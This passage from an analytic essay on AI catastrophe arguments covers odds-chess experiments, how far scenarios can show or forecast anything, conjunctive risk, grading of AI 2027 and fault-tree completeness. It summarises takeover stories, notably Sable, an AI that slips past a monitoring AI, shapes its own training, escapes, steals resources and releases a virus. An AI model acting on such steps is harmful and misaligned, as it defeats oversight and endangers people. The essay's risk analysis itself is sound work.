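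Failures at different checkpoints probably wouldn't be independent. An AI that could hide its intentions at one checkpoint could probably hide them at the next, and a company that ignored one warning because a rival was close behind would have the same reason to ignore another. A checkpoint also helps only if somebody recognises it. An amateur who loses to a grandmaster in 40 moves had 40 chances to play differently, but didn't recognise the ones that mattered. So the argument gives us a good reason to create checkpoints and make them work, but not much reason to assume that they will work.

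Titotal accepts that a rogue AI might be far more intelligent than us. But he argues that if people discovered it early, the world's armies could combine against it while it still depended on humans for electricity and computers. He adds that intelligence would be little help against a missile already heading for the AI's servers. One commenter on his post replied that discovering the AI early would itself be a contest of intelligence, because a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. Titotal also suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with us might help us defeat a more intelligent one that didn't. That would add greatly to our resources, provided that the helper's aims matched ours.

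How much skill it takes to overcome a head start is partly an empirical question. People can test it in chess by playing odds games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing.

### Stockfish without its queen

Titotal ran his experiment to answer the popular version of the chess argument. In that version, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Titotal is an amateur, and he estimated from his ratings on the free chess website Lichess that his tournament rating would be about 1100. If both sides started with the same pieces, he would have almost no chance of beating Stockfish 14.

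He deleted pieces from Stockfish's side of the board and played against the site's strongest setting, at which the program thinks for a second per move. He mentions no time limit for his own moves. When Stockfish was missing its queen, he won the first three games and lost only one of ten. When it was missing two bishops, he won two of the first four games, and he puts his win rate at about half. When it was missing a rook, he needed something like 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win, which makes his win rate roughly 2 per cent.

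He beat the queenless Stockfish by avoiding wild tactics and exchanging pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. He started with 39 points against 30, a 30 per cent advantage. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a 50 per cent advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to trap him with. The extra rook helped much less because it began the game shut in a corner. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

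The samples are so small that nine wins in ten games would fit any true win rate from about 55 to over 99 per cent, and two in four would fit almost any rate at all. The difference between the results for the queen and the rook is far too large to be luck, but the figure for the bishops is little more than a guess.

Even so, the experiment refutes the popular argument that a superior opponent can always find a way to overcome a lack of resources, because Stockfish couldn't overcome the loss of its queen against a casual player. Titotal is right that anyone who thinks AI would win from any starting position needs a further argument. He also says that we learn very little from the experiment about which disadvantages in a real conflict would be equivalent to a missing queen.

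### Engines that play for human mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for testing how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Like other engines built for ordinary chess, it looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor the move that a tired amateur would answer wrongly. Titotal suspected this after his games with the missing rook, and wondered whether a grandmaster who could choose traps with him in mind might do better.

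The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since built versions to do just that. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained Leela further on games it played without one of its knights. Its opponent was a program that imitates strong human players, so Leela could learn which positions such players handle badly. The new version then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Lenderman had 15 minutes per game, plus 10 seconds for every move.

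Two other matches come close to a before-and-after test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 an ordinary version of Leela, adjusted only for play against a weaker opponent, gave the grandmaster David Navara a knight and lost by 7 points to 3. In December, the specially trained version gave a knight to Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won by 9½ to 4½. In the games played at the same speed, three minutes plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. Two players and 24 games are too few to measure the improvement exactly, but the result reversed within nine months with the same handicap.

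*Search-contempt (2025)* reports that the older odds engines got stronger as they examined more positions, but only up to about 800 positions per move when playing without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines and got worse at odds chess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the Leela bots, explains why in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025). A deeper search finds the human's best replies, so every move looks hopeless and the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. A shallower search doesn't rule out moves that a person might well fail to answer. *Search-contempt* describes a new search method that reduces this problem and made the bots about 150 rating points stronger against people online.

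Strong players have since lost to Leela at much larger handicaps. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough online rating to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela would play without its queen, and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes for the whole game or slight variants of that. Kaufman therefore allowed the players one extra second per move. They played more than 400 further games with the extra time, and for several days nobody won the prize.

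Jeffery Xiong, an elite American grandmaster, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. The next-best player, Felix Xie, scored 25 to Leela's 32, and only two others managed around 30 per cent or more. Even Xiong's result is not strong evidence that he is the better player at this handicap. If you toss a coin 34 times, you will get 20 or more heads about one time in five, and the prize went to the first player to have a good enough run. Still, Xiong did win with the extra material.

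Anyone can play the Leela bots on Lichess, and by December 2025 people had played over a million games against them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* charts some of these games by handicap, speed and the human's rating. Its author warns that the results probably overstate Leela's strength, and guesses that they inflate its estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela also moves fast, and its opponents tend to copy it and play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Some groups contain only a few games, and one player's thousand-odd games caused a visible spike in one chart.

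### Slower games

Nearly all of these games were fast. The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in another forum thread, *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that fast games prove nothing because people make stupid mistakes in them. He wanted games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players won't often play such long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. But he partly agreed, since he expected the bots to perform several hundred rating points worse in slow games. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, called very fast chess a different game from normal chess.

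The slow match that gave that thread its title took place in January 2025. Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion then rated 2473, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives the score as 4½ to 3½ in Benjamin's favour. He won the first two games by steering them into closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long handled badly. Leela won the fifth after Benjamin miscalculated and lost a piece, and the other five games were draws. After the first day, Kaufman's team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000. Leela won the rest of the match by one game, though Kaufman says this could have been luck.

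The best evidence on slow play comes from an event in November 2025, which Blass organised and partly funded. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 38 games against players at a chess club, who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. There was prize money for wins and draws, and play was in person, which made cheating much harder. Leela played 31 of the games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen people at once on a home computer. The opponents' average rating was 2166, roughly twice titotal's, and the result corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without its rook.

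Most of the players at that handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low. In the 17 games against players with chess titles, Leela performed at 2417. The bots' developers report both figures, but they also link to the games, so other people can check them. People had to play very accurately to beat Leela. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won any of the games at rook odds with a score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

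The table lists the main matches from slowest to fastest. It includes two more by elite grandmasters, one by Fabiano Caruana (then world number two) and one by Hikaru Nakamura, which Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Leela–human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 min + 30 sec a move | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
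| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 sec | 3½–4½ | VnExpress |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 sec | 15–3 | Marcogio9 |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 sec | 8½–½ | Kaufman |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 sec | 9½–4½ | Kaufman |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 sec | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

The opponents and handicaps in the table differ too much to isolate the effect of extra time, but the developers made a more direct comparison. Playing blitz without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem at the same handicap. The developers estimate that a slow match would be fair against an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight.

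I know of no slow match in which a strong player faced one of these engines without its queen. The developers think that a person needs a rating of about 2400, close to the level of an International Master (the title below grandmaster), to break even at that handicap in blitz. If slow play took off the same 600 points, the break-even rating would be about 1800. This is a rough guess, because the difference could be larger or smaller without a queen. On those numbers, titotal would score only about 2 per cent in slow games against Leela, while a grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 98 per cent. The essay on forecasting superintelligence also predicted that a 2500-rated grandmaster should crush AlphaZero without its queen, which would play at about 1500.

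### What a queen is worth

Odds chess shows that resources can beat skill. Benjamin won a slow match against a far stronger player that started without a knight. It seems safe to say that at some handicap every engine would lose to every competent human, since an engine left with only its king can't win. So the premise that AI's abilities would outweigh humanity's resources needs its own defence, because a gap in ability, however large, doesn't guarantee it.

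But Stockfish's failure was also a poor guide to what an engine could do. A club player who concluded from titotal's results that an extra queen made him safe would have been right about Stockfish 14, but badly wrong about an engine designed to play without its queen. Leela didn't need to be better than Stockfish at ordinary chess to beat him, only to be trained against the kind of mistakes people make. When one AI system fails to overcome a safeguard in a test, the result shows only the minimum AI can do there, and a system trained to get past that safeguard might do much better.

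Even within chess, the amount of extra skill needed to make up for missing material varies. It depends on the weaker player's skill. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. The amount also depends on who moves first. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that in blitz without its queen, Leela broke even with opponents rated 2767 on Lichess when it moved first as White, but only with opponents rated 2607 when it played Black.

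The conversion is harder still outside chess, because we can't count each side's resources as we count pieces. Titotal's extra queen gave him 30 per cent more material, but he doesn't think 30 per cent more people would be enough against a superhuman AI, since generals have won battles when vastly outnumbered. An advantage that people can't use in time may be worth as little as his rook in the corner. The result also depends on how long people have to think. The organisers in Jerusalem gave each player 90 minutes, but in a conflict with an AI, that time would depend on how early people noticed the danger and how fast the AI acted.

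## What a concrete scenario can and cannot show

We can't learn from odds chess how much armies or power stations would help us against an AI, so people who want to know how an AI could overcome our head start usually ask for a story. They can use a story to prove that something is possible, to forecast what will happen, or to check an argument for gaps. A story that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

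Suppose you and a friend plan to take the last train home from a concert. The concert should end at 10:30 and the train leaves at 11:15, so your friend says you'll have plenty of time. You check by imagining the evening in order. The band plays an encore, you queue for your coats, and then you remember that the station locks its main entrance at eleven. Imagining the evening has shown you a gap in an argument that sounded complete, and the gap is there even if the band never plays an encore.

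If your friend had claimed that nobody could possibly miss that train, you could have refuted her by describing one way it could happen, however unlikely. But if you had bet her that you would get home at ten past midnight, that would have been a forecast, and every detail that affected your arrival would have mattered.

A scenario used as a possibility proof is a reply to people who think an AI catastrophe can't happen, and it fails only if one of its steps is impossible. A scenario used as a forecast has to be likely, or at least likelier than its rivals, and we can grade it as events unfold. A scenario used as a check mainly helps the person who writes it. An author who writes down who does what, and when, will soon have to explain details that the abstract claim "AI would kill everyone" leaves out, such as who keeps the power stations running afterwards.

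Scenarios can also expose gaps in policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, calls for stress-testing policy proposals with concrete scenarios. For example, a rule that lets engineers shut down a dangerous system might look sound until someone writes a scenario in which the system misbehaves on a Sunday night, when no engineers may be at work. But a scenario that reveals no gap is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because the writer may have overlooked a problem or invented a detail that avoids it.

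### Steps and routes

Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario coming true is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If each step had a 95 per cent chance, the overall chance would still be only about 36 per cent. Nearly every detailed scenario about the future is therefore unlikely, including those in which everything turns out well.

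The calculation goes wrong if we forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. A climber may have a one-in-three chance of getting up each of five cliffs. Multiplying those chances gives her less than half a per cent for all five, but if she has managed the hardest cliff, she will probably manage the rest. Similarly, an AI that has already deceived the company that built it will probably manage the later steps.

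Scott Alexander, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the reasonable objection to the case for AI danger is that it depends on several uncertain steps. AI might take a long time to surpass humans, then a long time to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome our head start. But he finds it hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the worst outcome within a decade below 5 to 10 per cent. Multiplying three 40 per cent chances, for example, still gives a bit over 6 per cent.

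A catastrophe might also happen in more than one way. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if several conditions must hold together, and disjunctive if any one condition would be enough. It describes both as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

An outcome that could come about in several ways can be much more likely than any one of them. If ten people each buy a ticket in a different raffle, and each has a 5 per cent chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. But if all ten share one ticket, they win or lose together, and the chance is only 5 per cent.

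Routes to an AI catastrophe probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that ten routes each have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, but none can succeed unless some shared condition holds, such as an AI being able to hide what it is doing. If the condition does hold, the routes are independent of one another. The total then depends heavily on how likely the shared condition is:

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that each route then succeeds | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
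|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

Each route has the same 5 per cent chance in every row, so two people could agree on the chance of each route and still reach totals that differ by a factor of eight. Adding more routes can never raise the total above the chance that the shared condition holds.

### Which weak points the routes share

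Critics sometimes complain that arguments about AI risk need a long series of events to happen one after another. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that there are several possible pathways, each of which could be enough, so that blocking one doesn't make us safe. He described four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- Somebody finds an algorithm for general intelligence after computers have become so powerful that thousands or millions of copies can run at once.
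- Intelligent machines design faster machines, which design still faster ones.
- An AI designs a more intelligent AI, which does the same in turn.
- People gradually hand over more of society's work because machines do it more cheaply.

These four routes could also make one another more likely. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might then find a way to make itself more intelligent. This makes the routes more dangerous in combination, but it also means they aren't independent risks. All four begin with somebody building a general AI, so anyone who thinks this won't happen has an objection to all of them.

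*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes more ways an AI could cause a catastrophe. It might need only enough skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It also might not have to escape. Its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they were confident it was safe. Or it might officially only give advice, but nobody would dare to ignore the advice because it had never been wrong.

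Sotala combined these possibilities into four example stories. In one, a single AI improves itself, escapes and attacks. In another, companies and governments come to depend on AI systems until the systems make all the decisions. In the third, several weak AIs expect to fail but still escape and attack early, because each fears that a stronger rival will act first. In the fourth, Google's advisory AI steers the company into dominating the world.

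Perfect confinement would stop the two stories in which AIs escape, but not the other two. A reliable way of giving AI systems the aims we want, however, would probably stop all four. Whether Sotala's list should make us much more worried therefore depends largely on how likely we think developers are to find such a method in time.

A doubter may also have a good objection to some routes to catastrophe that doesn't apply to others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Proof that superintelligence is impossible would rule out that kind of takeover but not the gradual collapse.

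Counting routes can mislead us too. An author could turn "the AI escapes" into ten scenarios by listing ten ways out of the building, but each should then get only a share of the original probability. A believer who adds routes this way treats connected events as independent, which is also the mistake in the argument from checkpoints.

### Why detail persuades

Added detail can nonetheless make a story sound more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half of the students judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown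 more than 1,000 people.

Any flood that fits the second description, which adds an earthquake, also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

Professionals made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

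Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. We also can't tell from this design which group was further from the truth. A forecaster who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible cause that the other group overlooked, and raised his estimate for a good reason. In that case the scenario helped him, and the people who saw the bare question were mistaken because they thought of too few ways relations could break down.

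Other experiments show more directly that a causal link makes an added detail persuasive. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a Mr F. from a health survey, 58 per cent said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the two facts concerned two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. *The Conjunction Effect: New Evidence for Robustness*, a later study from the University of California, San Diego, reports that many people still made the error when they received rewards and feedback for correct answers.

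Changing the question helped much more. In one version of the health survey, 65 per cent of people gave a higher percentage for men who had had heart attacks and were over 55 than for all men who had had heart attacks. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 per cent of people made this error. Among people who also estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11 per cent made it. Readers of an AI scenario could similarly imagine 1,000 possible futures, estimate in how many AI takes control by any means, and then estimate in how many of those it uses a virus.

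These findings also give some support to people who worry about the risk. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to think an outcome is more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, than if it can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing, even when the two are equally probable. A reader could therefore overestimate the chance of a vivid takeover story and underestimate the overall chance that something goes badly wrong.

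### Sable

Anyone who answers "how exactly?" has to choose how much detail to give. A reply with two broad paths, like Axios's, leaves people like Steinberg asking how again, but a detailed reply gives critics more to attack. Yudkowsky himself attacks such detail in his essay *Burdensome Details*, interrupting a forecast of an arms race to ask how anybody knows that it will be China. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis, even an unlikely one, is still valuable.

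The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a detailed story about Sable, an AI that becomes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, thanks to a new technique called parallel scaling. According to Alexander's summary, the company that built Sable uses all its chips to test it on hard mathematical problems. The company has told Sable not to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for any sign that Sable is thinking about doing so. But Sable develops a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise, and decides to escape. It influences its own training so that its new aims carry over into the weaker version that the company sells to the public. Copies of that version then find one another, steal the files they need to run Sable elsewhere, and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency.

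Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone at this point. Instead, it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and use AI across the economy to replace lost workers. Once Sable has either enough robots and factories or working nanotechnology, it no longer needs us. It then kills people directly, or expands its industry until they die as a side effect, perhaps because its waste heat has boiled the oceans.

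In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their extinction story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible alone, but they accept that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few such choices. They included alternatives where they could to show that other paths would lead to the same outcome.

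Alexander takes the danger seriously, putting the probability of catastrophe somewhere below 25 per cent, but he dislikes the story. He thinks it sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", and that each new twist gives readers another chance to call it crazy. His main complaint is about parallel scaling. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but as far as he knows nothing like it exists, and he thinks it conveniently turns a world of competing, gradually improving AIs into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, they should spend more time defending it, because it is where they disagree with more moderate people who worry about AI.

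How much this matters depends on what the story is for. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast, so the chance that parallel scaling never arrives is no objection to it. To show that a catastrophe is possible, the story needs only a technique that *could* exist, and Alexander more or less grants that. But his complaint is serious if we use the story to check the abstract argument. It suggests that the argument needs either a sudden jump in ability or a reason to think that people would waste the extra time that gradual progress would give them. Alexander believes that Yudkowsky and Soares think people would waste it, but Sable's story doesn't test that view.

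The alternatives within the story don't help much here. Sable can finish with robots or nanotechnology, but both endings follow the same jump in ability and the same escape, so in the table's terms they are two routes with a large shared condition.

### Nanobots and replacement stories

Bloggers and scientists who argue about AI scenarios have spent a lot of time on nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them. This starts a chain of manufacturing that ends in microscopic, diamond-like machines, which spread through the air, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Titotal, who played the odds games against Stockfish, argued in 2023 that research on building such machines atom by atom consisted mostly of computer simulations, with very little success in the laboratory. If simulations can't replace experiments,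 even a brilliant AI would need a long programme of laboratory work, and somebody might notice it.

Yudkowsky presented the nanobots as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so if titotal is right, believers who reply that they were only an example still have to defend that lower bound in another way. The nanobots also mattered to the argument because they let an AI kill everyone quickly without depending on human workers. An AI that had to build robots and factories instead would need people for longer, and they would have more time to notice it. So titotal's critique weakens the case for a sudden catastrophe much more than the case for a slow one.

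Refuting a scenario should generally weaken the claim behind it to the extent that other scenarios share the flaw. If we started with ten independent routes that each had a 5 per cent chance, and ruled one out, the total chance would fall only from 40 to 37 per cent. But if the routes shared the condition in the table's second row, and we learned that its chance was 10 per cent instead of 50, the total would fall from 33 per cent to less than 7.

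How the author chose the scenario also matters. If a believer offers the best route she has found after years of looking, its failure is evidence against her other routes too. The failure of a casual example is weaker evidence. Several failures in a row should count even if each scenario has a different flaw. Suppose you think it equally likely that half of a believer's scenarios would survive expert scrutiny or that only a tenth would. Your confidence in the more favourable view should drop from 50 per cent to about 36 after one failure, and to about 15 after three in a row.

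When someone refutes a catastrophe scenario, a believer in the risk can fairly reply with a new one if it avoids the old flaw and she admits how much the refutation weakened her case. She is being evasive if she presents a scenario as evidence, then calls it a mere illustration once someone refutes it. She is also being evasive if her new scenario has the same flaw in a different form, for instance if she replaces nanobots with another technology that would need just as many experiments.

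Refuting particular AI scenarios isn't enough to dismiss all of them in advance. Doubters would need a general reason, like the conservation of energy, which lets physicists reject any new design for a perpetual-motion machine without studying it. Without such a reason, a doubter who finds a new objection each time a believer repairs a scenario is being just as evasive as the believer. The two could save time by agreeing beforehand which steps every plausible scenario needs, and arguing about those.

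### How AI 2027 has fared

Unlike the story of Sable, *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it their best guess at what superhuman AI might look like and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", though they accepted that it was only one of many possible futures. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches people across most mental work, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

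Kokotajlo had some success with an earlier scenario, published in 2021, that covered the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises it highly but lists several mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he had predicted.

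The first checks of AI 2027 were also fairly encouraging. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. But one reader pointed out that the scenario had come out only in April, so a month's delay meant progress was already 20 to 25 per cent slower than predicted.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that progress on the quantities it had predicted was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 and reached only 74.5. The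 scenario also put a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real lead was no more than about two months.

A note from July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75 per cent, AI would be able to take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027. They also reported clear errors in the scenario. In it, China combined its AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and the leading company had better security than they think real companies have against today's AI agents. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it.

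For a detailed forecast, this is a respectable record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that most people erred in the opposite direction. But AI 2027's record is self-graded, and the choice of method affects the grade. The February grading averaged by category because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. This gave about 65 per cent, whereas a simple average of all the predictions would have given 75. The August grading dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from changing the list.

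Some of the measures are also estimates. The authors gave AI's speed-up of AI research a very low score. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the speed-up had been at the start.

More importantly, none of these gradings tests the prediction of catastrophe, because the scenario's AI doesn't turn on people until after the period graded so far. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that we can score benchmarks and revenue, but can't yet score the claims about whether AI systems really have the aims their developers intended. The scenario also has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and a more hopeful one, and both start from roughly the same premises. So even if every prediction up to August 2026 had come true, that would give us little reason to expect one ending rather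 than the other.

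## Why risk analysts miss dangers they have not imagined

A scenario describes only one way a disaster could happen. To estimate how likely a reactor is to melt down, engineers try to list every way it could happen and combine the probabilities. Serious accidents have still surprised them, even though they know a great deal about their valves and pumps. Both sides of the argument about AI rely on a similar list. A doubter who says there is no route to catastrophe has looked for one and found none that convinces her. Someone who expects a danger nobody has thought of is betting that the list is incomplete.

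### Fault trees

The engineers' main tool is the fault tree, which Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in 1962 for the Minuteman missile and Boeing later adapted to aircraft design. An analyst writes the failure she fears at the top of a page and asks what could directly cause it. She then asks the same about each cause, and stops when she reaches events she has figures for, such as a pump failing to start. She joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if they all have to happen together.

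Suppose a cellar floods in a heavy storm if its drain blocks or if both of its pumps break down. The drain blocks in one storm in 100, and each pump breaks down in one storm in 20. If these failures are independent, both pumps break down in 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 of storms. The chance of a flood in any one storm is 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0025), or about 1.2 per cent.

But both pumps run on mains electricity, and one heavy storm in ten cuts off the power. With that branch added, the chance of a flood is about 11 per cent, nine times as high. The owner's figures and arithmetic were all correct. She could have tested the pumps on dry days for years, and estimated more and more accurately how often they break down, without learning that a branch was missing. This is called the completeness problem: it is hard to know whether a list of the ways a system can fail has left any out.

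In 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the electrical cables for the plant's safety systems ran too close together (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). If each system had failed independently one time in 100, all five would have failed together one time in ten billion.

Analysts also overlook how the parts of a system affect one another, and how people respond to safety measures. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees have made floods rarer, but they have encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss from floods has risen.

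### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a tree of possible causes is missing a branch. They showed 93 people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The participants estimated how many of every 100 failures would fall under each branch. Two smaller groups of students did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

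People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of the failures to "all other problems" and another 39 per cent to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 per cent to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14 per cent. Most of that 39 per cent went instead to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

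The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Share of missing probability that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

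Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability to the right place. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still assigned more than half of the missing probability to the wrong branches.

The estimates had to add up to 100, so this test could show only that people divided the failures wrongly. In a second study, people who saw the shortened trees also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Similarly, a reader who sees three routes to an AI catastrophe might judge one less likely than a reader who sees six, even if both know their lists are incomplete.

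Nobody in the experiment checked why real cars failed to start, so the "right" answers are only the estimates of people who saw the whole tree. Some of the shift may also have been reasonable, because some causes fit under more than one branch. A corroded battery cable could go under either the battery or the starting system, and people whose tree has no branch for the starting system will naturally put it under the battery. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated this ambiguity from a failure to think of the causes. They found that both contributed, but that failing to think of causes was the broader threat to people's estimates.

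### Naming the causes

The 1978 experiment also found that a branch seemed more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such effects by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

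P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If we unpack A into separate causes A₁ and A₂, their combined support is at least as large as the support for A:

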